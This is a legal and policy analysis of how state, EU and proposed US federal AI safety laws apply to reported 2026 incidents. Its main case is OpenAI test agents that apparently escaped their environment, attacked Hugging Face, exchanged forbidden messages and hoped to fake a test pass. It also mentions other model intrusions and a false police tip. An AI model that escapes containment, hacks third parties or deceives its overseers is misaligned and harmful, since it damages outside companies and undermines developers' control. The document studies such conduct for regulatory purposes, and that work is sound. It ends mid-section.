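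The largest penalty for failing to follow the framework would be $1 million, or $2 million if the claim about the statement also succeeded. The Act does not define what counts as a single violation, and the attorney general might try to count each missing safeguard separately. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to press reports. One million dollars is about 0.008% of that, or roughly 40 minutes of revenue. Even for the smallest company that the penalty can reach, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Having to hand over internal documents in a lawsuit might hurt OpenAI more than the fine.

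### Why the Hugging Face incident did not count

California said that the July 2026 Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This surprising result follows from the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers only four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or bodily injury.
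- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk most naturally means harm on the scale set in the Act, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the known damage to Hugging Face was far smaller. The phrase could also be read to cover any harm from the type of event that might have become a catastrophe, but then the numerical thresholds would have little effect.

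The best argument that OpenAI had to report the incident is therefore that the agents deceived it, since reporting on that ground requires neither injury nor damage. The agents' forbidden messages to each other and their hope of faking a pass both suggest deception. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but arguably not the deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. However, escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also argue that agents trying to cheat in a test did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, though that is hard to defend when hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

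LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting duties in the three state laws. California's position is defensible, but the text does not require it.

Some of the narrowness comes from the bargaining over the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The final Act also contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts under the whistleblower chapter if it causes property damage alone, but counts under the reporting chapter only if someone is hurt.

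Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, says the Act also did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models or a May incident in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

The reporting deadlines also matter. If all three laws had been in force and had required a report when OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal system, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A report by 8 July would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's tests, but it would have given officials a chance to ask about them before the attack.

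Even a reportable incident can stay secret. Developers in California report incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but with the information anonymised and combined. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell a company that the developer's model has broken into the company's systems, although other laws may.

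### Proposals to close the gap

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act, which the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to a company post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise that outsider's confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout development, so that models cannot get around a developer's internal controls.

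This would be a considerable improvement, because the monitoring duty has no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it fits what happened to Hugging Face fairly well. But a company can monitor its models, find an intrusion and still have no duty to tell the state. To close the gap, legislators would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, for example by including any unauthorised access that a model gains to a third party's systems.

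The Act's required review will not do this automatically. By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it need not advise on the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office might act sooner by using its power to add reporting requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) emphasises that California's choices still matter outside the state. How California interprets the incident definition could influence officials in New York and Illinois, who will apply the same words.

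State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both S.B. 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Wiener's main interest has been outside checks. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February he predicted mandatory audits could return under California's next governor.

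KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. The leading companies would negotiate it among themselves, and outsiders would verify it. The lawmakers said that it would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. The pact would be voluntary, which is the weakness the state laws were meant to fix.

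### Whether penalties lead to weaker frameworks

All three laws penalise a company for breaking its own rules, which gives developers an incentive to keep those rules vague. A developer that promises to halt work at a precise threshold can be sued if it carries on, so promising only to "consider appropriate measures" is much safer. If lawyers draft frameworks with this in mind, the laws will put companies that made serious commitments at a disadvantage to those that made none.

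There is some evidence that this is happening. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators are weaker in places than their better-known policies. But the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored poorly in 2025 were vague before anyone could be fined for breaking them, and Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its promise to pause. A fine worth 40 minutes of revenue also gives a company little reason to rewrite its safety policy. Bad publicity, or the use of a broken promise as evidence in a larger lawsuit, is a more plausible reason, but companies would face those risks even without S.B. 53.

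The Act requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and internal use, but sets no standards for them. A company cannot leave a subject out, but it could comply by describing a feeble approach to each. New York's version is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The state's attorney general could argue that a page of generalities does not comply.

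Outsiders could also supply the standards. S.B. 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body published a good test for hacking ability, a company that ignored it would at least have to do so publicly. Bommasani and colleagues went further, arguing that policymakers should develop clear standards for what companies disclose.

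The law could also make it harder to weaken a framework. Currently, a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. That provision doesn't prevent it from loosening a rule, releasing a model under the looser rule the next day, and publishing the change and justification weeks later. A better provision would delay any weakening until some time after publication, or hold each model to the framework that applied when its training began.

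The ban on false statements already covers misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A developer that writes a weak policy for the regulator and a strict one for its customers therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises the strict policy and does not follow it.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, has defended laws that leave the substance to the companies. The case for such laws is that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, so a standard that legislators set today may be wrong already and will probably be out of date soon. If companies have to publish what they do, outsiders can compare their practices and criticise the bad ones. This is a good reason for legislators not to choose a pass mark for a virology exam, but a much weaker reason for letting a company publish a rule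 without a clear trigger. A state could require a company to specify, for every threshold in its framework, a test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and the consequence, and still let the company choose all three. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to decide before February whether High hacking ability was enough on its own.

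## How the European Union enforces the AI Act against model developers

In California, a developer can break the law by departing from its own safety framework. The EU's AI Act instead puts the main safety duties in the statute, and a framework is one way for a developer to show that it has met them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce these duties against developers of general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers since 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The duties apply to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

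### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, the Commission presumes that a model is in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative. In exceptional cases, the duties can fall on a company that modifies somebody else's model.

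Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave).
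- Assess and reduce systemic risks "that may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model.
- Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Keep the model and its hardware secure against cyberattacks.

A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. This definition is much broader than California's. It sets no minimum value for harm to property, and a leak of personal data could count as a breach of fundamental rights. The Hugging Face incident may therefore qualify in Europe, although California did not count it.

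Article 55 also requires developers to keep track of incidents, so monitoring agents badly is arguably a breach in itself. In California, by contrast, bad monitoring can give a company more time to report.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is supposed to fill in the detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to adopting and following a safety framework.

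Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes several of the Code's provisions. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, and may continue to develop, sell or use it only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model that describes how the company has used it, including to build other models, and outlines plans for its development over the next six months. Unlike the general rule in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which concerns deployment, the Code's rule on acceptable risk also applies to development. However, the developer still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

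The Code is voluntary, and the Commission cannot fine a developer for breaking it without showing that the developer breached the Act. But signatories rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, and a signatory that ignores its framework loses that evidence. In California, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may depend on what one sentence of OpenAI's framework means. In a similar dispute under the AI Act, the Commission could accept OpenAI's reading and still argue that the safeguards fell short of Article 55. A vague framework therefore protects a company less under the Act than in California, although "adequate" safeguards are also hard to define.

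*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but it has the same legal duties. A developer in Meta's position must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. In practice, the developer would need to explain how its own tests, safeguards and incident procedures satisfy each part of Articles 53 and 55, without a ready-made checklist. Once the EU publishes official technical standards, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover.

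### From a question to a fine

The AI Office can investigate a developer on its own initiative. A business that builds products on the developer's model can also file a complaint (Article 89), and the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the office an alert (Article 90). A company that was attacked by a model but does not build products on it has no special right to complain under these provisions.

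The main steps come from the Act and from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure.

| Step | Article of the Act | What the Commission can do | The developer's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and anything else it needs to assess compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline, and a warning about fines |
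| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to test it | Confidentiality; a chance to object that an expert is not independent |
| Request for measures | 93 | Ask for compliance or for risk reduction | Reasons and a hearing (Article 94); a chance to offer binding commitments instead |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit sales of the model in the EU or take it off the market | The same |
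| Fine | 101 | Fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, and access to the file |
| Court review | 101 | Defend its decision | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The Commission can request information and test a model before it opens formal proceedings, though it does not have to take every step. It can fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

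The power to evaluate models means the Commission no longer depends on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes how the Commission still relied on such offers in May 2026. OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer. The Commission can now demand a model's weights, its source code, and any level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. In a dispute about whether a model has a dangerous ability, the Commission would not have to rely on the developer's tests.

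At the next step, the current text of *Article 93*, published by the European Commission, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU), but oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To request better safeguards, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It could instead restrict or withdraw the model, and it seems strange to make this easier than requesting better safeguards. Keeping a model off the European market would also not stop a developer from testing it in California.

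The procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures in an emergency, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Act's provisions on model developers do not mention interim measures and the articles the regulation is based on authorise only the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines.

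The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, the maximum would be roughly $390 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

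If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition cases, a fast-growing developer's maximum fine rises the longer its case takes. The actual fine must be proportionate to the breach, and the Commission must take account of the developer's commitments under the Code. Injured people receive none of the money and have to rely on other law for compensation, such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

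Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The developer can reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's evidence without redactions. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

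### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026, the Commission was still at the first step with both companies. After the companies' first briefings in July, officials told The Indian Express that both would supply more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and the other to developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner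 in charge of technology, had confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Commission then asked both companies about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg dates this to October, but in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the Commission sent incident-specific questions on a Friday, which would have been 6 November. The two reports may refer to different letters. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had happened in Europe.

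Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If she is right, the duty to keep track of incidents may be easier to enforce than the duty to report them.

She also said the Act requires outside testing of very capable models. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it, so this expectation comes mainly from the Code. The Commission may find it harder to enforce against companies that have not signed the Code.

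According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or found that either company had broken the Act.

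The Commission is under political pressure from both sides. Soares reports that researchers and campaign groups urged it to use its powers early, and that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law. A case against the two best-known American AI developers would probably provoke a similar response, so the Commission has good reason to choose a case that will survive in court.

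### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped model

The main legal difficulty is that the incidents happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's guidance, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption in similarly broad terms.

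According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official offered a narrower reading, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal experts doubted whether the Act covers such incidents.

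The official's reading has a sensible purpose, but Article 2(8) does not mention escape or effects on the market. Legislators presumably exempted research because a model in a laboratory cannot hurt the public, and that reason disappears when the model starts attacking other companies. As written, however, the exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model or put it into service. To place a model on the market, a company must supply it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anybody.

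The exclusion in Article 2(8) has one express exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The exception therefore fits a deliberate trial on live websites better than an agent's escape onto the internet. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic believed that its hacking tests were simulations.

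A better argument for the Commission starts from Article 55, which requires a developer to reduce risks that stem from a model's development. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model that a company only ever uses internally from the question of what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act covers. On the second question, the Code calls for risk assessment to begin during development. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

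Under this theory, the Commission would argue that a company selling frontier models in Europe failed to manage the risks of developing them, and would cite the attack as evidence. It would not have to show that the escape turned a test into a release. A developer could reply that development often continues after release, so the word "development" in Article 55 still has a purpose even if the Act does not cover anything before release. That is a fair reply, but it would leave the most dangerous tests of a new model outside the Act as long as the company runs them before release.

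Internal use could give the Commission another basis for applying the Act. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are excepted, but not for models with systemic risk. Pistillo likewise argues that the Act can cover models a company uses internally, while testing before such use stays exempt. If OpenAI's staff in Europe were already using the unreleased research model for ordinary work, OpenAI's claim to the exemption would be much weaker. This argument would not help the Commission if the company had only tested the model.

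The answer may therefore differ between incidents. The exemption for pre-market testing cannot protect a model that is already on sale, so the Commission would need to establish whether each model was on sale on the day of the incident. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so the exemption would not apply, but the harm was trivial and happened in the United States. The research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack is a far more serious case, but it also has the strongest claim to the exemption.

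Even if the Act applies, OpenAI may be able to contest a fine because of when the attack happened. The duties on new models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026, almost three weeks after the attack ended. EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and OpenAI could argue that no penalty applied in July. The Commission could reply that the Act had set out the fine since 2024 and had only delayed its enforcement. The Commission could also avoid this dispute by fining the companies for conduct after 2 August, such as continuing with inadequate risk assessments or giving misleading answers to its questions, which carries the same maximum fine.

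## Federal proposals: licences, power to block a model, and overriding state law

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but no American official has a power designed for that purpose. California came close to creating one in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, so the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

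The bill's liability rule required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation of S.B. 53.

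Earlier versions of SB 1047 would have let the state seek penalties for careless practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic objected in a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, asking legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" while the industry was still working out the best precautions. Legislators narrowed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it, saying it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for anything risky. By June 2026 Anthropic's position had changed, judging by the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

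### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The main frontier AI bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan agreed partly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

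In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for developers of advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would instead license outside evaluators. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, at least every six months. The department could revoke an evaluator's licence if its clients' models turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the client had failed to fix it. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

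The Secretary could then suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer whom the Secretary appoints, must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
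3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order that includes written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

The court could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge checks whether the Secretary had a reasoned basis for the decision, without deciding afresh whether the model is dangerous. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a company could lose the use of a model for six weeks before any judge considered the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could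 face ten years in prison.

The test for issuing an order, an "imminent catastrophic risk", is also easier to meet than it sounds. The risk must be "present or impending", but the underlying catastrophic risk, defined much as in S.B. 53, need only be "foreseeable and material". Such a risk can be present today even if the disaster is unlikely. The Secretary might cite OpenAI's own Critical rating of Astra for hacking, and OpenAI would presumably answer that its safeguards had reduced the risk. The Act would also make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if nobody was hurt, so the Secretary would probably have heard about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI.

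### Anthropic's alternative

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) describe its main provisions. The draft has the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 casualties and $1 billion, but differs on who can stop a model and how.

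| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce, which can revoke it | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request |
| Role of the court | Reviews the Secretary's final order | Decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
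| Later changes to safety standards | Commerce can write and update them | Congress has to pass a new law |
| State rules overridden | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting on catastrophic risk | The same, plus state action to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Without licensing, Bullock argued, evaluators would compete to sell developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft would require the judge to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model running. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would also take away powers that state courts already have.

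Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, considered the draft weaker than Anthropic's own policy framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework", as thezvi records in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

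Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed out that the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, and that the draft would let a court halt internal use and would require a report whenever a model broke containment and got into outside systems. The reporting requirement partly answers thezvi's criticism that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not trigger anything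 under the draft. Such an incident would have to be reported, though it probably would not justify a halt.

Anthropic has reason to fear that the government would abuse a power to block models. The Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, and in June the government used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, against two of its models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to both stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July. Bullock conceded that the powers Anthropic had weakened were the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily misuse. But the June halt shows that the government can already stop a model without a procedure designed for that. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to use the Act's procedure whenever imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial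 part of its reason for stopping a model, although an official could still give a different reason.

Neither design gets the timing quite right. A judge deciding a technical question from scratch may act too late, and six weeks is a long wait for a company if the Secretary is wrong or acting in bad faith. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model at once, but require a judge to review the evidence within days.

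### What the White House can do without Congress

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can specify which state laws it overrides, or a court can find a conflict, for example where a company cannot obey both laws. The president cannot override a state law by executive order alone.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore targets state AI laws indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. It does not excuse developers from complying with S.B. 53. To overturn that law, the task force would have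 to persuade a court that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law that was not aimed specifically at frontier models. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

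Political pressure has achieved more than litigation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The request has no legal force, and Congress had already rejected a blunter version of the idea in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

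### What would survive if Congress overrode S.B. 53

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside evaluation or incident reporting. A developer might argue about whether a law already in force is "new". *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the Act would override. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their rules on deployers, the protection of minors and government purchasing.

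If federal law had overridden S.B. 53 before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, California could not have penalised OpenAI merely for leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. The state could still have used consumer law if OpenAI had misled customers about those safeguards, and any business the model damaged could still have sued for negligence. But the state would have lost its right to incident reports and to summaries of the risks from internal use. S.B. 53's protections for whistleblowers would probably survive, because the federal clause does not mention them. They would matter more, since the FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower protections in its June draft.

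Even a preemption clause that spares general law needs careful drafting. Cimino cited federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents for preemption, but the two differed in how far they let injured people sue under state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let a plaintiff recover damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Anthropic says its draft preserves state liability law.

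The FRONTIER Act would restore much of what California lost, as federal law. Large developers would have to follow their frameworks, and a state attorney general who had opted in could sue if they did not. The penalty could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer whose safeguards were missing for 30 days could owe $30 million. But the Act would override state rules as soon as it became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

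### One national rule or many enforcers

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. He warns that conflicting requirements hit small businesses hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

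These arguments are weak when applied to frontier laws, which resemble one another and reserve their main duties for very large companies. The case for a single federal power to halt a model is stronger, because the same model runs in every state, a catastrophe would cross state lines, and the federal government has intelligence that states lack. Contradictory orders from several state courts about one model would not make anyone safer.

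It doesn't follow that only the federal government should enforce safety duties. A single enforcer can decide to do nothing, and the current administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws. States can also change their rules faster than Congress. Fiefia, criticising the June draft's three-year limit on state action, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The version introduced in July overrides fewer kinds of state law but does so indefinitely, which makes the objection stronger.

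Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. On 19 November she published an outline that would let state laws stand if they protect the public more than the federal law does. Under such a rule, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline. Other comparisons would be harder. For example, New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, while the federal maximum is $1 million but accumulates daily.

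The November elections improved the prospects for this version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. According to the roundup, Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, and the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

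By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals, and Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so they would need to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump would then have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto.

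## Government suits over misleading safety claims and dangerous testing

State attorneys general have been suing AI developers under long-standing laws rather than waiting for Congress to pass new ones. The ban on misleading customers covers claims about AI safety as it does claims about other products. California's suit against OpenAI over the July 2026 Hugging Face incident is the first a state has filed over attacks by AI agents.

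### How a safety promise becomes enforceable

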